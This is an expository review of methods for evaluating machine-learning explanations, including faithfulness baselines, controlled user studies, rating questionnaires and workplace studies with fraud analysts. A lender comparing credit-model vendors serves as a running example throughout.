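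They also ran a more convincing test, in which the correct directions were known. They created artificial activations by adding up random directions from a list of 3,200, about 20 at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the result. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

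This is possible because a few directions account for most of the activity. The most common 8% of directions make up about 55% of all activations at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, so an autoencoder can reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare directions. Similarly, a credit surrogate can match most decisions without capturing how the model treats unusual applicants. Rarity is only part of the reason. When all the directions were equally common, one type of autoencoder still reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another type recovered 99.9% of them.

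Both research teams recommend that anyone who reports such scores also report them for a random baseline. This would fit a wider call for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and potentially prove wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this call.

The lender could also use random baselines, but it would have to choose one that suits the score. An untrained credit network still computes something from income and debt, so an explanation of it can be accurate and rightly get a high faithfulness score. A better baseline for faithfulness is an explanation with its weights shuffled among the features. Selbæk and Hammer's shuffled curves were a baseline of this kind.

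If the vendor claims that the score shows the model has learned sensible reasons for its decisions, the lender could shuffle the repayment records among past applicants and train the same kind of network on the shuffled data. That network would have no real pattern to learn. If it also scored 0.8, the vendor's score would not be evidence that the real model had learned anything sensible.

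## Controlled experiments with people

A random baseline can expose a worthless score, but no computer test can show that a loan officer understands the lender's model. To find that out, researchers give explanations to some people and not to others, and then test both groups. One way to express the result is explanation utility, the gain in accuracy when people predict the model's outputs:

utility = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

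Suppose 100 loan officers study past decisions of the first vendor's model, and a random half of them also see explanations. All 100 then predict the model's decisions on 20 new applications. The officers who saw explanations get 16.8 right on average, or 0.84, and the others get 16, or 0.80, so the utility is 0.04. The lender repeats the experiment with the second vendor's model, and the averages are 0.70 and 0.55, for a utility of 0.15. The officers learned more from the second model's explanations, and accuracy is higher for the first model only because it approves 80% of applications, which makes its decisions easy to guess.

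The first result could also be due to chance. If the officers' individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.17, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of 50 extends about 0.07 either way, so the true utility could easily be zero when the measured utility is 0.04. The two groups also must contain different people, because officers who made predictions first without explanations and then with them might improve through practice alone.

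### Faithfulness and usefulness

In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how useful six methods that explain image classifiers with heat maps were to people. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after excluding uncooperative participants, analysed data from about 240 in each of three scenarios. In one scenario, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily distinguish by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox.

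Participants looked at five images with the model's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. The test images had no heat maps, because a heat map could reveal the answer. A control group trained with heat maps that were unrelated to the model and marked visually striking areas.

Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them. The table instead shows some of their results as percentage-point differences, averaged over the three tests.

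| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Heat maps unrelated to the model | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for spotting the classifier's reliance on the background, but it didn't significantly help people with the leaves. Saliency helped with the leaves but not significantly with the background. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. A method's utility therefore depends on the task, so a vendor that measures it on one task can't assume it will hold for another.

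Colin and colleagues compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured with a deletion test. The two were barely related, and in the two scenarios where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the comparison is across only six methods. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The methods' heat maps also look different, so a less faithful method might have been more useful because its maps were easier to read.

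They attribute the failure with the foxes to the fact that a heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not which features of those parts. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

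*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that compared real explanations with meaningless ones. In it, 796 online workers saw pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, each with a bar chart of its most important features, and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had looked more accurate in development but did worse in the real test, which used New York listings.

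The charts showed the weights of one of two types of linear model (ridge or lasso), SHAP values for a more complex model, or random numbers. These are the percentages of correct choices, for a version of the data with 19 numeric features and a "sparse" version with eight more:

| Chart | 19 features | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
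| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

The ridge charts showed the model's own weights rather than a surrogate's approximation of the model, yet on the sparse data people did much better with random charts than with ridge charts. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the charts and chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in five cases out of ten on the 19-feature data and six out of ten on the sparse data, almost exactly matching the results of people with random charts. Only SHAP on the sparse data helped people do much better than that strategy would have.

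Dinu and colleagues argue that nobody can measure interpretability directly. They treat a person's ability to interpret as a hidden quantity and infer it from the person's choices, much as an examiner infers mathematical ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty:

probability of a correct choice = 1/(1 + e^−(ability + easiness + other effects))

If the other effects are zero, someone with an ability of 0.3 has a 69% chance of choosing correctly on a comparison with an easiness of 0.5, but only a 45% chance if the easiness is −0.5. In the experiment, easiness varied so much between listings that it mattered more than almost any other factor, including most of the differences between types of chart. If the lender tested its two vendors' explanations on different applications, it might therefore mainly measure which applications were easier.

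### Four levels of correctness

Neither experiment changed faithfulness alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three earlier studies deliberately varied whether explanations were correct, but compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones. Those studies also measured how well people performed a task with an AI's help, so the effects might have come from changes in trust rather than in understanding.

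Baer and colleagues were able to set the correctness of explanations at four exact levels because they used no real model. They drew each curve as a random line of 200 points and added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place. The "AI" assigned curves with an added peak to Class A and curves with an added valley to Class B. The random line already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye, and subject knowledge could not help.

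A heat map over the curve marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, it covered the added peak or valley. In the others, Baer and colleagues moved the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct area. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. Even the fully correct heat map showed only where to look, so participants had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

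The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback, but could still see the heat maps. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
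|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Before collecting the data, Baer and colleagues chose five comparisons and decided that a drop of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20, would matter. They called a drop meaningful if it was statistically significant and they couldn't rule out a drop of 0.10 or more.

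| Comparison | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | −0.017 to 0.148 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | 0.070 to 0.222 | Meaningful |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.240 | Meaningful |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | 0.019 to 0.142 | Meaningful |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | −0.032 to 0.070 | No meaningful difference |

Correctness clearly mattered, since people did better with perfect heat maps than with poor ones. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. But people's accuracy at 70% correctness was only 0.044 above guessing. A further drop of 0.10 would have put them clearly below chance, so the last comparison had little room to show a meaningful difference. The two steps above it were about the same size, 0.066 and 0.081. The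 results therefore also fit a steady decline that stops when people are nearly guessing. Testing more levels between 100% and 70%, as Baer and colleagues recommend, would help settle this.

Average accuracy hides large differences between participants. With perfect heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who understood the model. For the lender, an average accuracy of 0.69 could mean that half its officers understand the model well and the other half don't understand it at all.

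The experiment supports using faithfulness as a minimum requirement more than as a basis for ranking. Explanations that often pointed to the wrong place were nearly useless, but even with perfect ones, more than half of the participants were below 0.8. It's hard to say where real explanations would fall on this scale, because an 85% overlap with a known region isn't the same as a score of 0.85 on a deletion test, and faithfulness metrics don't always agree with one another. Real methods may also make errors other than highlighting a neighbouring area.

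Every participant saw a heat map, so nobody can calculate explanation utility from these results. If people without one would have scored 0.5, the utility of perfect heat maps would be 0.19. But misplaced heat maps might be worse than none, because they draw attention away from the right place. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the near-chance results came from this distraction or from a lack of useful information.

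### Predicting the answer and knowing the reason

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heat maps, 12 mentioned peaks or valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two gave no pattern. Some of the nine may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to match shapes to answers without understanding why they matched.

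Conversely, at 85% correctness, only eight of the 17 people who described the rule correctly also predicted well. Some of the others may have known what to look for but not where, since the heat map was slightly off. A brief mention of "peaks" also counted as a correct description, so the count of 17 may overstate how many people understood the rule.

Forward simulation therefore measures only one of the abilities involved in understanding. A loan officer who can predict a refusal may still give the applicant the wrong reason for it. Similarly, the surrogate that used rent instead of income matched the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. An experiment for the lender should test whether loan officers can explain decisions as well as predict them, because the applicant needs the reason more than the prediction.

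The AI in this experiment also always followed the true rule, so a correct explanation accurately described both the AI and the task. A real credit model may rely on an accidental pattern in old data. A faithful explanation would then expose the bad reasoning, and it would be useful if it led officers to distrust the model. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice bad reasoning when an explanation faithfully describes it.

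### Simpler models

The complexity scores discussed earlier rest on the assumption that people understand simpler models better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with online workers, using models that predict housing prices. Dinu and colleagues report that participants in this study could better simulate a model's predictions when it used fewer features. Lage and colleagues varied the length and complexity of explanations and how often terms were repeated in them. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that participants in that study preferred shorter and simpler explanations.

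Dinu and colleagues didn't find the same benefit. Their charts showed between one and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on whether people chose the more accurate model. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone working out a predicted price has less to add up with two features than with eight. But people can know how to add up the features without knowing whether a model trained in Los Angeles will work in New York. The number of features may therefore be a reasonable proxy for how easily an officer can reproduce a decision, but a poor one for how well she can judge whether to trust the model.

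Even very simple models can confuse people. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) cite studies in which people found the formula of a linear model confusing, or assumed that the feature at the top of a decision tree was the most important one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, asked how people react to a model that is only partly readable. Their models predict an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, which a person can read, and then adding a correction from a black-box model that accounts for interactions:

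*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + κ(*x*)

Here *g* is the readable part and κ is the correction. To express how interpretable the whole model is, they use a π-score:

π = R² of *g* / R² of *f*

Both R² values are measured against real outcomes. A purely additive model always has a π-score of 1. On wine-quality data, the full model explained 48.1% of the variation and the readable part alone explained 32.8%, so the π-score was 0.328/0.481, or 0.68. On energy-use data, it was 0.20.

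The π-score measures how much of the model's predictive power comes from the readable part, not how easy that part is to read. When Wang and colleagues limited the wine model to eight features, it predicted just as well, but its π-score fell from 0.68 to 0.41 because the correction supplied more of the predictive power. The longer model therefore scored higher. Neither the π-score nor interaction strength accounts for how many features an additive model has.

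They also surveyed 57 students, who rated how easy it was to understand and explain each model's prediction on a scale from 1 to 5. Every student saw a seven-feature linear model and a partly readable model with six features and a correction that made up 10% of the prediction. Each student also saw either a partly readable model with a 40% correction or a 14-feature linear model. The differences were small. Students rated the model with the 10% correction almost as highly as the short linear model and higher than the long one. Ratings were lower when the correction was 40%, and some students called that model "vague and not as trustworthy".

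The survey suggests that people may accept a small hidden part in return for a shorter explanation, but it tested neither their understanding nor the π-score. The 10% and 40% were shares of a single prediction, whereas the π-score concerns variation across a whole dataset. Even within the same model, a correction could be small for one applicant and decisive for another.

### Preferences that reversed

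Ratings like these are easy to collect, so it would be convenient if they could replace tests of understanding. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues checked whether ratings predict performance, and whether results from forward simulation carry over to real decisions, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

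In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them received both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Own decisions: share who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
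| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The preference reversed between the two tasks, and people making their own decisions preferred the explanations that left them more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when deciding about a meal themselves they can skip it and accept the advice. An ingredient list takes more thought, so people may have trusted it without checking. In a further study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

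Overall accuracy would have hidden the danger because it was nearly the same for both kinds of explanation, about 0.74 with similar meals and 0.73 with ingredient lists when weighted by how often the AI was right. A lender that wants its officers to catch wrongful refusals should therefore report their accuracy separately for cases in which the model is wrong. Overall, people with explanations did no better than the AI would have done alone. They did slightly better than people who saw only the AI's advice, 0.74 against 0.68, although the advice-only group had just 19 people.

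In the prediction task, participants already knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have scored about 0.75, higher than the actual average of 0.64. There was no group without explanations, so the task can't show whether either type of explanation was useful. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and obtained the same main results, so the reversal of preferences is unlikely to be due to chance.

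Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations that can't help people predict a simple model are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is compatible with the reversal, because an explanation can pass a minimal test and still fail at work, where people choose how much attention to give it.

### Explanations that explain nothing

A placebic explanation sounds like an explanation but adds no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people's ratings can be used to detect such explanations. Their 189 participants chose the best age for various people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. A calculator provided the right answers. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the right answer, and another also saw a placebic explanation, such as that claiming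 at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw an explanation they could act on, such as that people who expect to live long should claim later because this raises their monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations.

| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.05 |
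| Actionable explanation | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations clearly beat placebic ones, but the evidence that they beat no explanation is mixed. They reduced error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation, which wasn't statistically significant, but participants who received them earned significantly larger bonuses. Bonuses shrank with each year of error and reached zero at four years, so near misses earned money but differences between large errors had no effect.

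Participants were about equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations, whether the explanations were placebic or actionable. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings can't be used to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. The results support this less clearly for participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them, where the study established neither a difference between the two groups nor that the groups were equal. The questions about the agent included whether people had enjoyed it, and there is little reason to expect enjoyment to depend on the quality of the explanations.

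The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the experiment tested how well people learned a task, not whether they understood a black-box model. A vendor could easily produce a placebic explanation for a credit decision, such as "Your application was refused because your overall profile did not meet our criteria." Asking applicants what they would change might reveal that this explanation is empty, which a satisfaction survey could miss.

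### A questionnaire with three factors

Silva and colleagues designed a questionnaire to score explanations of any kind on a common scale. People rate 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", from 1 to 7. The score is the sum of the ratings, with negative statements reversed, and can range from 30 to 210. They tried the questionnaire on 286 online participants who answered common-sense questions with advice from a virtual agent. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, all written by the researchers, and one group saw none.

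| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the main feature | 170 |
| Table of feature importance | 167 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

People who received no explanations still gave them 158 out of 210 points, or more than 5 out of 7 per statement. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher. A vendor could therefore advertise a respectable-sounding score for a system that gives no explanations.

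Silva and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer alike, to reduce the questionnaire to 14 statements in three groups. They interpret these as transparency, usability and simulatability. Cronbach's alpha was 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, so answers within each group were consistent. But Silva and colleagues haven't yet validated the short version on new participants. The simulatability statements also rely on people's own judgment of whether they could reproduce the agent's reasoning, and nobody checked that judgment.

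As evidence of validity, Silva and colleagues report that the full questionnaire correlates with established measures of trust (0.56) and of the agent's perceived social competence (0.43). Its correlation with the number of correct answers was only 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. The questionnaire is meant to measure understanding, but because it correlates much more strongly with trust and likeability than with performance, it may largely reflect a general good impression. Counterfactuals had the highest questionnaire score, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

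The other experiments also allow a comparison between ratings and performance:

| Study | What people rated | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Explainability, 30 statements | Correct answers | 0.15 |
| Baer and colleagues, all levels | Five statements about the explanations | Correct predictions | At most 0.24 |
| Baer and colleagues, 100% correct only | The same five statements | Correct predictions | 0.28 to 0.43 |
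| Shymanski and colleagues | Satisfaction with the agent | Test error | −0.07 |
| Shymanski and colleagues | How much explanations helped | Test error | −0.32 |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Satisfaction with the practice | Test error | −0.39 |

The last three correlations are negative because a lower error is better. The strongest correlations in the table may make the ratings look more valid than they are. Shymanski and colleagues showed participants their errors and bonuses during the test and asked for ratings afterwards, so people who knew they had done well may have credited the practice or the explanations.

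Baer and colleagues gave participants no feedback during their test. They adapted their five statements from a widely used satisfaction scale that they say has not been properly validated. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but were barely related to accuracy unless the heat maps were fully correct. When the heat maps were 55% correct, people did barely better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heat maps were fully correct. Self-ratings thus appear least informative when explanations are flawed, which is when the lender would most need a warning.

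### Sokol and Vogt's criticism

Tests of performance also have problems. Sokol and Vogt argue that user studies became the gold standard before anyone had done the groundwork. Researchers reuse questionable procedures or invent new ones, and the results are hard to compare and often contradict one another. Explanations sometimes improve people's performance, sometimes have no effect, and sometimes make it worse. Sokol and Vogt attribute much of this to context (who receives an explanation and for what purpose), which many studies neglect.

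In the experiments above, Grad-CAM helped people with huskies but not with foxes, and preferences for the meal explanations reversed when the task changed. Most participants were online workers or students with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Professionals may use explanations differently because they know the subject and face the consequences of their decisions. Several experiments used simulated AIs or explanations written by people, so they show what an explanation of a certain quality can do, but not whether LIME or SHAP reaches that quality.

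Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately. They would use technical metrics to check whether the method produces accurate information, and studies with people to check whether the presentation works for a particular audience. They think methods for producing counterfactuals, for example, need only technical checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That seems optimistic, given that Silva and colleagues found high ratings for counterfactuals but no significant gain in accuracy. It also seems to conflict with Sokol and Vogt's own view that results rarely carry over from one context to another.

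They are also sceptical of replacing participants with language models to save money, because they think the models can't capture the variety of real settings. To find out whether explanations help its own officers, the lender probably has to test the explanations on them, and detecting small effects takes many people. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. With the same assumptions, detecting a utility of 0.05 would take about 150 per group, or 300 loan officers in all.

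## Studies of people at work

Workplace studies tend to be small because few employers can spare hundreds of staff for an experiment. Their advantage is that professionals do their usual job on real cases, and researchers can measure what the employer cares about, such as money lost to fraud. But researchers have less control. With only three or four professionals, they can't give explanations to one group and withhold them from another, so the same people have to work under every condition, and practice can distort the comparison.

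A workplace study also needs to compare explanations with the model's prediction alone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues for omitting this comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen, and they did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with neither. They never saw the prediction alone, so it may have produced the whole improvement.

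### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom work at the financial technology company Feedzai, studied how analysts review orders for a large online retailer. A random forest gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between and can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

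All three available analysts took part. They reviewed 500 past orders under each of seven conditions, and about 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the real queue. In the first condition they saw only the order details, and in the second they also saw the risk score. In the next three they also saw the six most important features according to TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), TreeInterpreter or LIME. The first two of these methods are designed for tree-based models. In two placebo conditions, the six features were random or irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

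The main measure was percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times its value. Declining a genuine order costs 0.8 times its value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times the order. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn $400 from each of the 85 genuine orders ($100 from the sale and $300 from future purchases), or $34,000 in total. An analyst who misses eight frauds and declines ten genuine orders loses 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200, so the regret is 9.4%.

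| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
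| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The second row is the baseline for the explanations. None of the three methods significantly improved regret or accuracy over that baseline, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The risk score saved an average of 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations (2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%), because the averages count each escalation as ten extra minutes.

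Accuracy is a poor guide here. If 15% of orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. In the example with $100 orders, that analyst's regret would be 13.2%. LIME has the highest accuracy in the table and the highest regret.

The study is too small to rule out an effect of explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, of which the analysts caught about 37 with the risk score alone and 29 with LIME added. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of LIME runs from catching 5 percentage points more of the frauds to 26 points fewer, so either a modest benefit or considerable harm is possible.

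The order of the conditions is another weakness. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. One analyst told the researchers they had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. Another double-checked them. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, although they would have at work. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

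Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with only the risk score, 36% with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter. They were less confident with placebo explanations than with real ones, so unlike the participants in the pension experiment, they could tell sensible explanations from empty ones. But this made no clear difference to their decisions. If the lender asked its officers whether explanations made them more confident, they might say yes even though the tool only slows them down.

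### An earlier result with the same analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had already tested the same methods with the same three analysts. They used 200 or 300 orders per condition, half of them fraudulent. Accuracy was 62% with the order details alone, fell to 51% when the analysts also saw the risk score, and was between 57% and 60% with explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus, Bento and colleagues report that it was not.

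The two studies' results therefore differ less on explanations than on the risk score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the unrealistic share of fraud in the first study, among other differences. But that share can't explain the reversal unless it also changed the analysts' error rates. At the same error rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have been lower with the score (72%) than without it (77%). The analysts may have behaved differently because so many orders were fraudulent, or the drop may be partly due to chance, since its p-value was 0.08. The lender can avoid such an effect on behavior by testing explanations on a realistic mix of applications.

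Jesus and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations were repetitive, using only 34 of the 111 available features, with one feature appearing in 90% of the explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45%. A stability metric would tend to give LIME's repetition a high score, but the analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster.

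### Comparing a computed score with the decisions

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed how well each method's explanations matched the features that fraud analysts consider important. For fraudulent orders, LIME scored 2.05, lower than both TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (2.21). This agrees with the analysts' results, in which LIME had the highest regret. But with only three methods, a score unrelated to regret would put LIME last one time in three, and the differences in regret between the methods weren't significant. The score also rewards plausible explanations even when they aren't faithful to the model.

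The researchers also used simulated users, machine-learning models that stand in for the analysts. Each model is trained to predict whether an order is fraudulent from the information an analyst would see. If adding an explanation doesn't improve its predictions, the explanation probably contains no extra information about fraud. The simulations matched the disappointing results from the real analysts, according to *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023).

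Chen and Talwalkar recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. An explanation could help a tired analyst by drawing attention to a detail in a long record, but it would not help a program that reads the whole record. An explanation could also contain useful information that people overlook.

### Matching papers to reviewers

Organisers of scientific conferences often choose reviewers using affinity scores, which estimate how closely a reviewer's publications match a paper. In one survey, 20% of the people who make these choices found the scores not very useful or not useful at all. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, looked for additional information that would help, but tested it on a substitute task with 271 online workers.

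Participants read a short summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. They saw an affinity score for each article, and four of the five groups also saw highlighted text. In the hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details. People who saw only the affinity scores answered 46.6% of the hard questions correctly. Accuracy was 35.2% with SHAP, which highlighted the words that raised or lowered the affinity score, and 36.7% with an automatic summary highlighted in each article. Most participants in every group with highlights still found them helpful.

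The affinity model was right on only a third of the hard questions, no better than choosing one of three articles at random, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of why it preferred an article could do little to help people find the right one. Kim and colleagues also designed highlights that did not use the model and instead marked the sentences in each article most similar to those in the summary. With these highlights, accuracy rose to 58.6%, and the average time for a hard question fell from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds.

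Kim and colleagues tested no conference organisers, so it is unknown whether these results apply to them. In April 2023, Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the study, were still planning tests in more realistic settings. The substitute task also suited the new highlights. When a summary fitted more than one article, Kim and colleagues added a detail that appeared only in the correct article, and a search for similar sentences can find such a detail. A real paper may have several suitable reviewers, with no single sentence to distinguish them.

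Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the fraud and matching studies that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". That conclusion is too broad for one study with three analysts and another with online workers. Both studies also concentrated on cases where the model was uncertain or often wrong. Loan officers who review borderline applications are in a similar position, so the results are a reasonable warning to the lender. They are weaker evidence about explanations of decisions that the model gets right.

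### Are white-box models easier for professionals?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested white-box and black-box models on people who work in relevant fields. Through an online platform, they recruited 168 people from school education, who saw models that predict which students will fail, and 168 from real estate, who saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. The tasks were not from the participants' own work, and their answers had no real consequences.

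Each participant saw one white-box model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black-box model, a random forest with or without SHAP. They predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the feature most important to the model overall. They then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between white-box and black-box models on either task. Participants predicted outputs best with a random forest, without SHAP in the education study and with it in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important feature with a decision tree, because many chose the feature at the top or in one of the last boxes. In both studies, participants rated the white-box models significantly more confusing than the black-box ones. Bell and colleagues later write that the two kinds of model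 didn't differ on any of the four measures, which contradicts their result for confusion.

Bell and colleagues explain this result by saying that extra information can overload people. The random forest without SHAP came with only a general description and a list of feature importances, whereas the white-box models also came with a formula or a tree diagram. But every participant had the list of importances, so asking them to name the top feature mainly tested whether they used the list. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misunderstood this task and looked for the most important feature for the particular student or house. Each study had only about 160 answers for each kind of model, so it could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

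They suggest that black-box models may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable. The random forests in the survey give this claim little support. Among the quarter of cases the forests ranked highest, 70% of positive predictions were correct for students and 78% for houses. The best white-box model that participants saw did equally well in each study. Another black-box model, which no participant saw, reached 85% for houses.

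A scorecard that gives white-box models high marks by definition assumes an advantage that Bell and colleagues looked for and didn't find. Their results aren't strong enough to justify giving black-box models higher marks. An auditor can read a small tree to check whether any branch uses postcode, an advantage that neither of their tasks tested. A scorecard could record under functionality that people can inspect the model, and leave the usefulness entry empty until someone has tested the model with its intended users.

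### What AI researchers make of automated scores

The people who choose or approve a model may see only scores for its explanations. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) studied how AI researchers and practitioners interpret such scores. They first interviewed nine people, five of them research scientists at large technology companies. These five said that automated scores were almost always their default for judging free text, because collecting human ratings takes too long. Interviewees also found the scores hard to interpret. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". Comparing a score with one's own judgment is a sensible first check, but someone who always requires the two to agree will trust only scores that add nothing to their own opinion.

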